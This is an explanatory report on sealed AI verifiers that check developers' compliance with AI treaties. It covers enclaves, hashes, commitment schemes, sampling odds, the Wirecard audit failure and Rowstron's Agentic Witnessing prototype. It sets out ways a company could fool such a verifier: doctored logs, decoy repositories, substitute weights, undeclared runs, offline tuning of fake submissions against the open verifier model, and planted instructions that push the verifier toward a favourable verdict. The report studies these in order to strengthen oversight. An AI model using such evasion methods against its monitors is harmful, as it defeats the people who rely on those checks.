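# Authenticity and completeness of the code, weights and logs shown to an AI verifier

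## What a sealed AI verifier sees and what it cannot see

An AI verifier is an AI model that reads a developer's confidential files inside a closed computing environment and releases only a verdict on whether the developer followed a rule. The rule might come from a treaty, a domestic law or a contract. So far, AI verifiers exist mostly as proposals and small prototypes.

The demand for a sealed AI verifier comes from a conflict between two parties. The inspecting party (the Verifier in technical papers) is the state or body that wants assurance that a rule is being followed. The inspected party (the Prover) is the company or state whose AI development the rule covers. The inspecting party wants detail, which the inspected party is most reluctant to give because its code and models would be very valuable to a competitor and possibly more so to a rival military. Harack, Trager and colleagues,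 in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this the transparency-security tradeoff. They judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computations but could after about five years of serious effort.

### Why let a model judge

Arms control has usually relied on human inspectors, but an inspector who reads a leading model's training code will remember some of it. As Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification*, software can run in a form that keeps and transmits only what the job requires, and both sides can inspect every byte of that software beforehand. The inspecting party also needs to keep its tests secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them, and a test for knowledge of biological weapons has to contain some of that knowledge.

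An ordinary program could check a rule that is a matter of arithmetic, but most interesting rules require a reader's judgment, such as whether a large codebase anywhere loads data from a forbidden source, under whatever name. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) argues that a capable model could act as the trusted third party for such loosely defined questions, which are too unwieldy for the cryptographic methods of computing on private data. In one of its examples, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores personal data insecurely. The two agree on a model, a prompt and a permitted output of YES or NO. The model then reads the code and gives its answer, which can leak at most one bit of information about that code.

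*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a similar verifier, an "evaluations bot" that rival states would build together and both trust to run tests on a secret model. The paper estimated that this was one to four years away, provided models became competent, trustworthy and hard to manipulate. Rowstron has since built a prototype, described in *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), whose auditing model may answer only true, false, unsure or error.

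Shumailov and colleagues set three conditions for such a model. It must retain nothing between uses, information must flow in and out only along agreed paths, and the model must be both able and inclined to do the task properly. They concede that the resulting guarantees are heuristic and weaker than a cryptographic proof. Harack's point about reading software to the byte applies only to the programs around the model, because nobody can read a neural network's billions of numbers that way. The environment therefore has to ensure that nothing is retained, using a filter that passes only the permitted words and a machine that the operators wipe afterwards.

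An AI verifier may also misjudge the material it can see. When Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check solutions to a graph-colouring puzzle, it was right only 35% of the time. That model is long out of date, so the figure is a poor guide to current systems. But models wrote a correct program for checking the puzzle more often than they checked solutions correctly themselves, which suggests giving an AI verifier tools to run as well as files to read.

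### The sealed environment

An enclave is the usual candidate for the seal. It is a protected processor mode in which the chip encrypts everything in memory with a key that even the machine's owner cannot read. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software it has loaded.

In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) report a live test of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on an Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. They used unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the engineering consortium MLCommons. The setup was meant to hide the prompts from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators. Gemini was the model being tested, not the verifier, but an AI verifier would need the same kind of seal. The test was an advance on a 2024 trial, which used the much older GPT-2 and five rows of test data.

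The pilot is also some way from what a treaty would need. Enclaves protect their contents only if the cloud operator and the chip manufacturer do not collude. In this pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and helped vouch for the enclave's software. AVERI, the evaluating organisation, accepted that it could not inspect some of the code that ran the model. Harack thinks the technology is probably good enough to protect commercial secrets, but would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China.

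### What the inspected party hands over

The source code is the text of the programs that prepare the data, run the training and operate the finished model. Developers keep it in a repository, which normally holds earlier versions too. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who copies them has the model. Scher and Thiergart calculate that the 405 billion weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 take up a little over 800 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. The training data is the text, images and other material from which the model learned. Logs are records that the machines write as they work, listing the time, the chips in use, the batch of data that went in and the size of the model's errors. Together, these materials make up the submission.

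Code, weights and logs differ considerably in how hard they are to fake. A log is a text file, so anyone with an editor can change a line. Someone must have done the computation to produce a capable model's weights, but that doesn't establish which run produced them or what data it used.

### Hashes, signatures and samples

Almost every proposed safeguard relies on the same few tools. One is the hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any file, whether one line of text or 800 gigabytes of weights, into 256 bits, written as 64 characters. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash or to recover the contents from the hash. A company can therefore hand over a hash today and the file months later, and whoever holds the hash can check whether the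 file has changed.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes how hashing would work in a sealed audit. A language model inspects private code inside an enclave, and the audit result includes the code's hash, which the company can publish without revealing the code. This works only if outsiders cannot guess the file, since anyone who guesses it can confirm the guess by hashing it. An inspector could also hash a forbidden dataset and look for a match among the company's files. But deleting even one comma changes a file's hash, so the inspector would have to read the data to recognise an altered copy.

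A digital signature lets anyone confirm who signed a message and that nobody has altered it since. The signer keeps a private key, which is a long secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a signature that passes a check against the public key. The check doesn't establish whether the message is true. A company can sign a false log, though the signature is then lasting evidence that the company vouched for it.

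Random sampling reduces the number of records an inspector has to check. Suppose a company has handed over hashes of a million log records, 1% of which are false, and the inspector picks records at random and demands the originals. The chance that *n* picks all miss the false records is about 0.99 to the power *n*, so 300 picks have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only one record in 10,000 is false, 300 picks have about a 3% chance, and it takes about 30,000 to get back to 95%. These figures assume that the company cannot predict the picks and, less safely, that the inspector can recognize a false record on opening it.

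Sampling can deter even a powerful state, according to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on checks between rival governments. A state that must hide its cheating fails as soon as one check detects it. The draft uses a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell that cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty for getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. It also notes that a stray bit flip can cause a hash mismatch, so the parties need an agreed way to tell a fault from fraud before they accuse each other. Sampling cannot find a record that the company never listed, however many listed records are checked.

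### What the seal shuts out

Shumailov and colleagues consider it an advantage of their design that the model has no data beyond what its users supply. Without outside data, the model cannot look up who its users are and treat them differently. For a compliance check, the same isolation is the main weakness. A human inspector can ask to see another server room, telephone a former employee or notice that a building draws more power than the paperwork explains, while the sealed model has only the submission. The model also keeps no memory between checks, so it cannot notice that this quarter's logs contradict last quarter's unless somebody gives it both.

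Even if the model makes no mistakes, understands every line and cannot be manipulated by text planted in the files, it can only judge the files it is given. If the submission is false, the model's verdict on the company will be wrong even though it judged the files correctly.

A sealed verifier could detect some forgeries by their internal contradictions, such as overlapping timestamps, chip counts that do not add up, or a log that the accompanying code could not have written. A good model would probably find these faster than a team of people. But a careful forger would remove the contradictions first. Shumailov and colleagues observe that running such a system in an enclave in practice restricts the parties to open models, whose weights are known, because each side must be able to check what is running. They also observe that an adversary with an open model can work out offline which inputs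 fool it. A company could run its own copy of the agreed verifier on a fake submission, fix whatever the model flags, and repeat until the submission passes.

Most of the literature on automated compliance leaves the genuineness of the inputs to others or to later work. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), a research agenda for software that assesses AI systems against regulations, lists proof of what the inspecting software has been given as an open problem. A mathematical proof that a piece of code is safe does not solve this problem because, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out, it does not assure the recipient that the system in front of them is running that code.

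A breakdown by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, shows how much lies outside the seal. They divide the checking of a large-scale AI rule into four jobs:

- confirm that the declared models and outputs came about as claimed;
- confirm that the declared models, data and code have the properties that the rule requires;
- account for all use of the known data centres;
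- rule out hidden data centres and hidden collections of chips.

"Declared" here means self-reported. An AI verifier can check the properties of the code, weights and logs it is given, which is hard to do any other way without revealing secrets. It takes the rest on trust, including whether the submission is authentic and complete.

### An invented treaty

In a hypothetical case, two states sign a treaty that requires each to declare every training run above 1e26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication) and forbids training on a listed dataset. A company in one of the states has 100,000 accelerators, which are specialised AI chips, each with a peak of 1e15 operations a second. It submits a repository, final weights and logs covering 90 days, and declares runs totalling 2.0e26 operations. An AI verifier, on a machine that both states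 accept, reads the whole submission and returns the word "compliant".

The company's chips could perform 1e20 operations a second at peak speed, or about 7.8e26 over the 90 days. The declared runs account for roughly a quarter of that. The remainder does not by itself prove that there was an undeclared run, because chips rarely sustain their peak speed and the company presumably also serves customers and runs small experiments. But it is large enough to include one. A run of 1e26 operations would occupy the whole fleet for under twelve days at peak speed, or about 29 days at 40% of peak.

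The company could have broken the treaty and still obtained its verdict. The easiest way is to doctor the logs. If the listed dataset was used in a declared run, a short script can replace its name throughout the logs with that of a harmless dataset, and the AI verifier then reads a consistent but false record of the run.

A company can do the same for code with a decoy repository. It submits a copy that contains no trace of the forbidden dataset and would train a good model, but it launches its real training from another copy.

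With substitute weights, the company submits a model it trained within the rules, perhaps a smaller or older one, while its customers or its government use a different model trained on the listed data. Every test the AI verifier runs gives an accurate result for the submitted model, but the verifier never tests the model in use.

The company could also train another model with 1.2e26 operations without declaring it, and leave that run's code, weights and logs out of the submission. Every file the AI verifier reads would then be genuine, and every line of the logs would be true.

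## Integrity, authenticity, accuracy and completeness

The company in the invented treaty could cheat in four ways, and a safeguard against one of them may do nothing about the others. Words like "genuine" and "verified" hide the difference, because they run together four properties that evidence can have separately:

- Integrity means that a file has not changed since a stated moment.
- Authenticity means that a file is the one that the real development process used or produced.
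- Accuracy means that the events in a record really happened, in the way the record gives them.
- Completeness means that nothing the rule covers is missing from the submission.

Integrity, authenticity and accuracy can hold for a single file, while completeness can hold only for a whole submission. Judging completeness requires some knowledge of what exists outside the submission.

### How the properties come apart

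Suppose a company writes a training script in January, gives the inspecting party its hash, and never runs the script. In June the AI verifier receives the script and the hash matches. The script has integrity, but it isn't authentic, because it was never used for training.

Accuracy doesn't guarantee authenticity either. A company might keep the log of a run that followed the rule and present it as the log of a similar-sized run that broke it. Every line would be true and unedited. A log can also be authentic but inaccurate, for example if engineers alter the training software before the run so that it records the name of a harmless dataset no matter which one it loads.

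Suppose the real project's repository has 4,000 files, and the company removes the one script that fetches the forbidden data before submitting the rest. The remaining 3,999 files would pass any test of integrity or authenticity, but the submission would be incomplete. If the company instead submitted everything it has and mixed in some invented files, the submission would be complete but partly fake.

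An audit can also stop applying to the model in use. Suppose a company submits the weights that its customers are using, then loads a different model onto its servers the next day. The verdict remains correct for the submitted file, but the file on the servers has lost its integrity because it has changed since the audit. Nobody outside the company will know unless someone keeps comparing it with the audited file.

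Authenticity also depends on what the company claims a file to be. The weights of a small research model are authentic if the company presents them as the product of the run that made them, but not if it presents them as the model behind a commercial product. Scher and Thiergart list the problem of making sure that evaluators have the correct model among the main difficulties of evaluating another country's AI, separately from the quality of the tests.

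The treaty company's options look like this:

| Way of cheating | What it breaks | What it can leave intact |
|---|---|---|
| Doctored logs | Accuracy, since the dataset's name is false; authenticity, since the machines wrote a different file | Integrity, if the first hash comes after the edit |
| Decoy repository | Authenticity; completeness, since the real repository is missing | Integrity |
| Substitute weights | Authenticity as the model in use; completeness, since the model in use is missing | Integrity; the accuracy of the logs from the substitute's own training |
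| Undeclared run | Completeness | The integrity, authenticity and accuracy of every file supplied |

None of the four necessarily breaks integrity. A hash can only reveal changes made after the company computed it, so a file forged before then will still match. Doctoring the logs would break integrity only if the inspector already held a hash of the original lines.

### The direction of a test

Financial auditors work in opposite directions to find false entries and missing ones. To test whether a recorded sale is real, they start from the entry in the books and look for a supporting document, such as the carrier's receipt for the goods, which is called vouching. To test whether the company left a sale out, they start from a receipt and look for the entry, which is called tracing.

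The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the rules for auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, warns that auditors cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. They have to sample from a source that includes the omitted items. The standard suggests sampling shipping documents to find unrecorded sales, and the company's later cash payments to find unrecorded purchases. Payments can reveal these purchases because a company can leave a bill out of its books but will usually have to pay it.

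Suppose a company ships 1,050 orders and records 1,000 of them. An auditor who checks all 1,000 entries will find a receipt for each and miss the other 50 orders. If the auditor starts from the receipts instead, 60 picked at random have about a 95% chance of including at least one for an unrecorded order. This assumes that the receipts come from the carrier, because a company that keeps the only copies can throw away the 50 for the unrecorded orders.

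An AI verifier can do a version of vouching very quickly, by taking a line in a training log and looking for the code that should have written it, the batch of data it refers to and the checkpoint saved at that step. But each of these searches, however thorough, starts from something the company handed over. To find an omitted run, the AI verifier would have to start from something the company did not select, such as a delivery of chips or a model that customers are using, and look for the matching run in the submission.

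The treaty example contained one test in the right direction, which compared the declared operations with what 100,000 chips could have performed. That test is reliable only if the chip count is accurate, and the company can lower the count if it comes from the company's own files.

Even vouching is weaker inside the seal than in an ordinary audit, because the inspected party wrote both the log and all the files that support it. In an ordinary audit, the carrier's receipt is useful because an outside party, the carrier, wrote it.

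### Wirecard and the outside witness

Auditors deal with this weakness by seeking confirmation, a written answer from an outside party, such as a bank, about a figure in the company's books. Under PCAOB's *AS 2310*, the auditor chooses what to confirm and exchanges the request and answer directly with the outside party, so that nobody can intercept or alter them. The outside party has to know the facts, and the auditor has to consider any information suggesting that it is biased.

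The 2020 collapse of the German payments company Wirecard is a good test of that rule. The PCAOB standard is American and its current version is newer than the case, but the principle is basic. A senior auditor quoted in The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years* called independent confirmation of bank balances "equivalent to day-one training at audit school".

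From 2015, Wirecard claimed that a trustee in Singapore, Citadelle Corporate Services, held large sums for it in escrow accounts, where a third party holds money for others. In February 2016 Wirecard's auditor, EY, wrote to Citadelle asking for the balances. The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023) reports that Citadelle's director replied in writing that his firm held no Wirecard money, which was true. EY asked Wirecard to "clarify the matter". Wirecard's head of accounting explained that the trustee had meant "direct cash" rather than "trustee cash", and added that EY would surely receive a second confirmation. The same day, Citadelle confirmed that it held about €150 million.

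Wirecard supplied the wording of the new letters. According to The Straits Times' *Jail for Singaporean, Briton over offences linked to Wirecard* (2026), the company's chief operating officer, Jan Marsalek, sent a draft to Citadelle's director, who put the text on his own letterhead and e-mailed it to EY. EY therefore received a false answer even though it dealt with the third party directly. The director issued 13 false letters between 2016 and 2018, covering nearly €1.1 billion. A Singapore court sentenced him to ten years in prison in January 2026, and he said he would appeal.

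EY had asked a trustee about the accounts instead of the bank, which would have known whether they existed. People with first-hand knowledge told the Financial Times that between 2016 and 2018 EY did not check with OCBC, the Singapore bank where the accounts supposedly were, and relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and the trustee. EY said in its defence that Singapore's bank secrecy laws required it to rely on the trustee. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there, as Fortune (2020) reported.

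Wirecard then said that the money, by now supposedly €1.9 billion, had moved to two banks in the Philippines. This time the banks themselves answered EY, saying they could not match the account numbers to any account, according to Wirecard's statement in The Philippine Star (2020). One of them, BPI, also told EY that a certificate for the money was "bogus", its president recalls in Inquirer's *BPI, BDO decry fabricated docs on Wirecard claims*. Yet the false certificates seem to have come from inside the banks. An official quoted in Inquirer's *Officials* blamed at least two junior branch employees. A document from the right institution was therefore not enough to prove that the money existed, and the fraud came out only when the banks checked their own accounts.

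Germany's parliament investigated the affair and, in a 4,500-page report, heavily criticised EY for repeatedly approving the accounts, according to the Daily Herald. Other firms have also had trouble with confirmations. When the PCAOB explained its new standard in the Federal Register (2023), it cited continued findings from its inspections and enforcement cases in which auditors failed to keep control of the confirmation process.

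For AI, the obvious outside witnesses are the cloud provider that rents out the chips, the chip manufacturer and the power company. They may be independent enough for a contract between two businesses, but perhaps not for a treaty between rival states, because the inspected state's government could pressure any company in its territory. A power company under such pressure would be no more reliable a witness than Citadelle.

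According to the PCAOB standard, a blank form on which the outside party fills in the balance may produce more reliable evidence than a form that states the balance and asks for agreement. An inspecting party should likewise ask a cloud provider how many chip-hours a customer used, without suggesting a number. The standard also forbids auditors to send confirmations through an intermediary whose controls the audited company can override. The same rule would exclude data-centre measurements that pass through the inspected party's own servers on their way to the AI verifier.

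### Four claims, of which the AI verifier checks one

Baker and colleagues break verification into four claims. Claim 1A is that the declared uses of AI chips are accurate, and 1B is that those uses comply with the rule, assuming 1A is true. Claim 2A is that known clusters have no large undeclared uses, and 2B is that there are no large hidden clusters. They separate 1A from 1B because a company that breaks a rule in a declared use can either describe that use falsely or describe it honestly and hope nobody notices the violation.

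If all four claims are true, the company has not used AI chips on a large scale to break the rule. "Accurate" has a wider meaning in 1A than defined above. A declaration in this scheme describes how a model or an output came about, so checking it means checking both that the records are true and that the weights and code are the real ones. Claims 2A and 2B together amount to completeness.

An AI verifier answers 1B. In one of Baker and colleagues' examples, a company honestly declares training data that happens to contain prohibited biological sequences. A model could search for these in a dataset far too large for people to read. But its answer is conditional on 1A, 2A and 2B being true. Doctored logs, a decoy repository or substitute weights make 1A false, because the verifier then checks activity that did not happen, or code or weights that are not in use. The treaty company's undeclared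 run makes 2A false. A secret data centre would make 2B false, much as a secret facility undermines a state's nuclear declaration.

A company that wants to cheat needs to defeat only one of the four checks, and will presumably choose the easiest. Baker and colleagues conclude that the chance of detecting a violation is roughly the chance that the weakest check detects it. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI verifier catches 99% of the violations in honest files, that other checks catch 60% of false declarations, and that an undeclared run has a 20% chance of discovery. The company would presumably choose the undeclared run and be caught about 20% of the time. Raising the AI verifier's rate to 99.9% would not change that figure. This estimate assumes that the ways of cheating are about equally difficult and expensive, which they may not be.

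It also doesn't account for a violation being split into parts. A company might do 0.6e26 operations of forbidden training under a false declaration and another 0.6e26 with no declaration. Each part is below the treaty's threshold of 1e26 operations, but the total is above it. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a buffer, for instance by setting each check's threshold at half the overall one.

### Could a capable enough model notice by itself?

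One could object that this underrates the AI verifier. A real AI project produces thousands of files that refer to one another, and a forger has to make all of them consistent. A sufficiently capable verifier might find a file that contradicts the others.

The treaty company's chips have a combined peak of 1e20 operations a second, so completing a run of 1e26 operations in ten days, as a log might show, would require them to work at about 116% of their peak. Omissions can also leave traces. The code may import a module that isn't in the repository, the checkpoint numbers may jump from 6 to 8, or a settings file may specify a starting model that nobody submitted.

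The most useful comparisons involve numbers that someone could get only by doing the computation. If a log records the model's error on a batch of data, an AI verifier with enough computing power can run the checkpoint on that batch and check whether the error matches. The verifier can extend this check by replaying parts of the training. A determined forger could still fool a partial replay, and Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to do this as an open research problem.

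Checks of this kind make forgery harder, by an amount that depends on whether the company could have produced a consistent set of files without following the rule. A company that submits substitute weights could produce one easily. It trained the submitted model within the rules, so it can supply the real code and logs for that run, and these will be consistent with the weights. The only false claim is that the submitted model is the one in use, and nothing in the files contradicts that claim.

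Making an AI verifier more intelligent does not help it detect a clean omission. Suppose two companies each train the same two models and hand over identical submissions, *s*, but one of them also trains a third model and keeps that model's files elsewhere. The verifier receives only *s*, however capable it is, so its probability of raising an alarm, *P*(alarm | *s*), is the same for both companies. If it catches the cheating company half the time, it also accuses the honest one half the time.

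Some companies may cheat carelessly, and a good AI verifier would probably catch them. But a company that plans an undeclared run can keep it in a separate repository from the first day, so there are no references to remove later.

Noticing a contradiction doesn't settle whether the evidence is authentic, either. In March 2016 EY had a plain contradiction that took no special skill to spot, since the man supposedly holding the money had written that he held none. EY asked the company it was auditing for an explanation, and within a day it had received one, followed by a new letter. A sealed AI verifier that answers "unsure" is in a similar position if only the inspected party can supply the missing explanation. It will get another file from the same source, and this one will be consistent with the rest.

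The AI verifier's inputs from the two companies differ once they include something that the inspected party did not write. Suppose the inspecting party puts its own electricity meter on each data centre and adds the reading to the files. The honest company's input is then *s* with a reading *m*, and the cheating company's is *s* with a higher reading, because training the third model used electricity. The cheating company now has to invent harmless work to explain the difference. That is much easier if it can write the records after seeing the reading, so the inspecting party needs a way to lock the records before then.

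## Commitments and chain of custody

A company can lock a record without disclosing it by giving the inspecting party the record's hash, called a commitment. The company sends a hash of every log file, code version and checkpoint soon after its machines write it. Weeks or months later, the inspecting party issues a challenge by picking some of the hashes and demanding the files behind them. The company opens those commitments by placing the files in the sealed environment, where a program hashes them again and compares the results with the stored hashes.

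An inspector could confirm a guess at a short log line by hashing the guess and comparing the result with the company's hash. To prevent this, the company adds a long random number to each record before hashing it, and hands over the number when it opens the commitment. The company still can't find a second record that matches the hash.

### Why the order matters

Commitments help only if the company makes them before it learns which records would be convenient. Once it has handed over the hashes of a day's logs, it can no longer invent harmless experiments to explain that day's electricity reading.

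The challenge has to come after the commitments, because a company that knows before it commits which 300 records the inspecting party will open can make those 300 true and falsify any of the others. But the company has reason to fear an inspecting party that picks records by hand, because a rival state could use every challenge to open the most valuable files.

The two sides can choose what to check with a coin toss that uses a commitment. The inspecting party sends the hash of a secret random number, the company replies with its own random number, and the inspecting party then reveals the secret number. An agreed formula turns the two numbers into a list of items to check. Neither side can steer the list if the other chose its number at random. The inspecting party could still refuse to reveal its number if it doesn't like the list, so the rules should make it forfeit that challenge if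 it does so.

A matching hash shows only that the file existed by the time the company handed over the hash. If hashes are due once a day, an employee has up to a day to doctor a log before its hash is due, and hourly hashes cut that to an hour. No deadline helps if engineers have altered the training software to write a false dataset name from the start. The inspecting party can also set an earliest date for each record by issuing a new random number every morning, which the company must include in that day's records. The record must then have been finished after the number was issued, but its contents may be older, since the company can paste the number into an old log.

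A company could also commit to both a true log and a doctored log for the same hour, and later open whichever suits it. Each hash matches only one file, but the company can send any number of hashes. The agreement therefore has to define slots, such as one per chip per hour, and allow only one hash for each. It also needs a rule for files that the company says it has lost. If there is no penalty for losing a file, the company can avoid opening a false one by claiming to have lost it.

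### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

The parties need a lasting record of the commitments. They can keep it in an append-only log, a list whose keeper can add entries but can't change or remove them without detection. The usual way to build one is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so the newest hash depends on every earlier entry. If an inspector writes down the newest hash in June and someone later alters an entry from March, all the hashes after that entry change, and the inspector will notice that the June hash no longer matches.

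A hash chain gives no protection if the company keeps the only copy, because it can rebuild the whole chain with new dates. A countersignature prevents this. Each time the company sends a new hash, the inspecting party signs it together with the time of receipt and sends the signature back. The company then can't back-date an entry, and the inspecting party can't later deny having received the hash.

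If two states inspect the company, it could keep two hash chains and show each state a different history. Each chain would be internally consistent, so neither state could detect the deception from its own chain alone. Comparing their newest hashes would reveal the difference. If the states don't talk to each other, they can agree on an outside witness that countersigns only one hash for each position in the log, and reject any hash without its signature. This works as long as the witness doesn't collude with the company.

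A public blockchain can serve as the witness, since many independent computers hold the same list. *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* (Santos, 2026) describes a small system that stores a hash on a blockchain each time code written with an AI assistant changes. Santos estimates the fees at about $18 to $35 per 10,000 entries, although the live deployment held only 14 entries, on a test network. An AI developer would probably still object to a public log, because rivals could see how often it saves its work.

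According to Santos, outsiders can use such a log to check that an entry existed by a certain time, what order the entries came in, and which signing key added them. They can't tell whether the contents are true, because the operator can fabricate a record before committing to it. Anyone who steals the signing key can also add false entries that look valid.

### How many records to open

The odds of catching a false log record by random sampling follow from a general formula. If a fraction *p* of the committed records is false and the inspecting party opens *k* of them at random, all the picks miss the false ones with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of opening at least one false record is therefore

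1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

This treats the picks as independent. If the inspecting party never picks the same record twice, the chance is slightly higher.

| False records | Records opened | Chance of opening at least one false record |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | About 95% |
| 0.1% | 3,200 | About 96% |
| One in a million | 3,200 | About 0.3% |

The formula doesn't include the total number of records, so if 1% are false, 300 picks work about as well on a billion records as on 100,000. For a 95% chance of detection, the inspecting party needs roughly 3/*p* picks when *p*, the fraction of false records, is small. If it opens *k* records and finds them all true, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/*k* of the total are false. Sampling is impractical in the last row of the table, where the inspecting party would have to open 950,000 of a million records for a 95% chance of finding the single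 false one.

How much this matters depends on how many records the violator falsifies. The treaty company's 100,000 chips run for 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. Suppose the company has to commit to a record of what each chip did in each hour, and it disguises a forbidden run of 1.2e26 operations as customer work. At 40% of peak speed, the run takes the whole fleet about 35 days, so about 39% of the records are false. Ten records picked at random have a better than 99% chance of including at least one false record.

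The company may be able to break the same treaty by falsifying one record. If the dataset's name appears only in a settings file read at the start of training, one false line there can hide the use of a forbidden dataset. Random sampling limits the share of records that are false, but it is no more likely to select that file than any other record. An inspecting party can improve its odds by opening every settings file, dataset list and checkpoint record and sampling only the rest. It then relies on the company's labels to identify those files, unless the AI verifier sorts them itself.

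Sampling cannot reach records to which the company never committed. Requiring a hash for every chip and every hour helps a little, because a missing hash leaves a visible gap, but the inspecting party can only notice gaps for chips it knows about.

### Deterring a cheater who might succeed

Sampling can miss cheating, so its value depends partly on how a cheater weighs the chance of escaping detection. The rule about detection and penalties in the working draft on checks between rival governments draws on Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, which studies protocols that let several parties compute a joint result while keeping their own data secret. Cryptographers usually designed these protocols either for parties who follow the instructions but try to learn others' data, or for parties who might do anything. The first kind gave little protection, and most of the second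 kind were too slow to use.

Aumann and Lindell modeled an intermediate kind of cheater, who will break the rules but doesn't want to be caught. They thought this described many companies, politicians and diplomats, who can't risk the embarrassment. They say a protocol has deterrence factor ε if the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε.

Their own protocol uses commit and challenge to produce such a factor. One party prepares two encrypted copies of the program that will process the secret data. The other party picks one at random and has it opened for inspection, and they then use the unopened copy. Someone who corrupts one copy has a 50% chance of being caught, so ε is 1/2. With ten copies, nine of them opened, ε rises to 9/10.

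As Aumann and Lindell stress, this doesn't rule out successful cheating. If ε is 95%, the draft's rule requires a penalty only about 5% larger than the gain from cheating. If the verifier picks 3,200 of a million records and only one decisive record is false, the penalty has to be more than 300 times the gain. A state that expects a lasting military lead from a single forbidden model may not believe that any penalty is that large.

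Old commitments remain open to challenge, so the chance of finding the decisive record rises somewhat over time. Checking 3,200 newly picked records a year for ten years would raise it to about 3%, but by then the model would have been in use for years.

A penalty also requires someone who believes the accusation and will impose it. In Aumann and Lindell's basic model, a party that detects cheating can't prove it to a judge. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends the model by giving the honest party a certificate that proves the cheating. The honest party can publish the certificate without revealing its own data, and nobody can forge one to frame an innocent party. According to the paper, fear of public humiliation or legal trouble would then deter cheating even if ε, the probability of detection, is small.

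For an AI treaty, a hash mismatch is close to that kind of evidence. If the company signed the hash in March and signed a different file in June, anyone can check that the two don't match. It is harder to prove that a file with a matching hash is false, because someone has to judge its contents, which requires disclosing them to that person.

### Agentic Witnessing

Rowstron's prototype from April 2026 combines several of these tools around an AI verifier. The company first hashes every file in its repository and writes a list that pairs each filename with its hash. It then hashes the list, signs the list and its hash, and sends both to the verifier before the first question. The verifier has commands to list the files, search them and read one. When a file arrives, the verifier hashes it and aborts the audit if the result differs from the hash on the list. A company that watches which files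 the verifier is reading therefore can't swap in cleaner versions.

Both sides also keep a hash chain of their conversation. The chain starts from the hash of the file list and a signed ticket that sets the terms of the session:

*H*₀ = hash(list hash, ticket)

*H*ᵢ = hash(*H*ᵢ₋₁, *q*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ)

*q*ᵢ is the AI verifier's *i*-th request and *a*ᵢ is the company's reply. The two sides sign the running hash as they go, so neither can later change what the company showed. When the AI verifier reaches a verdict, the company countersigns it together with the chain, and the inspecting party receives a short certificate. The AI verifier's detailed reasoning goes into a separate report that only the company can decrypt, for example to defend itself in court. The company learns the verdict before it countersigns, so the rules would need to treat a refusal to sign as a failed audit.

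The inspecting party runs its own model, which breaks a broad question into small ones. Each reply must be true, false, unsure or error, so it carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and a session of 40 questions can leak at most about 80 bits. Without a limit on questions, an inspecting party could ask for the first bit of a secret key, then the second, and so on. But the limit applies to one session, so four sessions could in principle reveal a 256-bit key. Response time can also leak information. Rowstron suggests a constant reply time, such as 20 minutes, but didn't build it.

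Rowstron tested the system on 21 published computer science papers whose code is on GitHub, treating the code as if it were private. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the auditing model, and each audit took about 20 to 85 minutes. The first two of five questions were whether the code implemented the system in the paper and whether there was good evidence that the code had produced the paper's results. The model answered "yes" to these in 37 of 42 cases. Rowstron looked at the other five, and the model's objections seemed correct.

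He then repeated the test with the wrong paper for each repository, picked at random from the same set. All 42 answers to those two questions were "no", which rules out a model that simply approves whatever it sees. But a paper about a different system should be easy to tell apart from the code, whereas a decoy repository would closely match the company's description. A harder test happened by accident when an early draft of Rowstron's own paper described limits on the number of questions before he had programmed them. The system reported that the code only partially implemented the paper.

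The other three questions concerned only the code: whether it seemed complete and tested, whether it was of production or prototype quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. The choice of paper should not have affected these answers, but 18 of the 63 (29%) changed between the two runs. Rowstron puts the change at less than 20%, which holds if the total includes the answers to the first two questions. He considers the changed answers borderline cases.

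As a further check, he gave Google's coding tool, Gemini CLI, full access to the papers, the code and the verdicts. It agreed with every answer to the first two questions and disagreed with 11 of the others. In one repository, the source files turned out to be empty shells. The sealed model had correctly answered that the code did not implement the paper. With no memory between questions, it then called the code complete. The check isn't very independent, since both systems used Gemini 3 Pro.

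Rowstron emulated the trusted hardware, because the processor in his test machine lacked the secure mode, and he also emulated the attestation. The model ran on Google's servers, so everything it read left the enclosure. This was harmless for public code but would not be harmless for a frontier developer's repository. The experiment therefore tested the conversation and the model's judgment, but not the enclosure's security, which was left for later work.

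Even with real hardware, the hashes would show only that the files didn't change during the audit and that the company vouched for them. The company computes the list of hashes itself, moments before the questions begin, so it can list the files of a decoy repository and every one will match. It can also leave a file off the list, and the AI verifier will have no way to ask for it. A listed file may contain hidden instructions that push the verifier towards a favourable verdict. The chain of custody preserves signed evidence of those instructions but doesn't prevent them from influencing the verdict.

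The inspecting party could learn more from the list only by comparing it with hashes that the company handed over months earlier, while using the code. A match would show that the repository existed then, but not that the company used it to train its model.

### Valid proofs, misleading certificates

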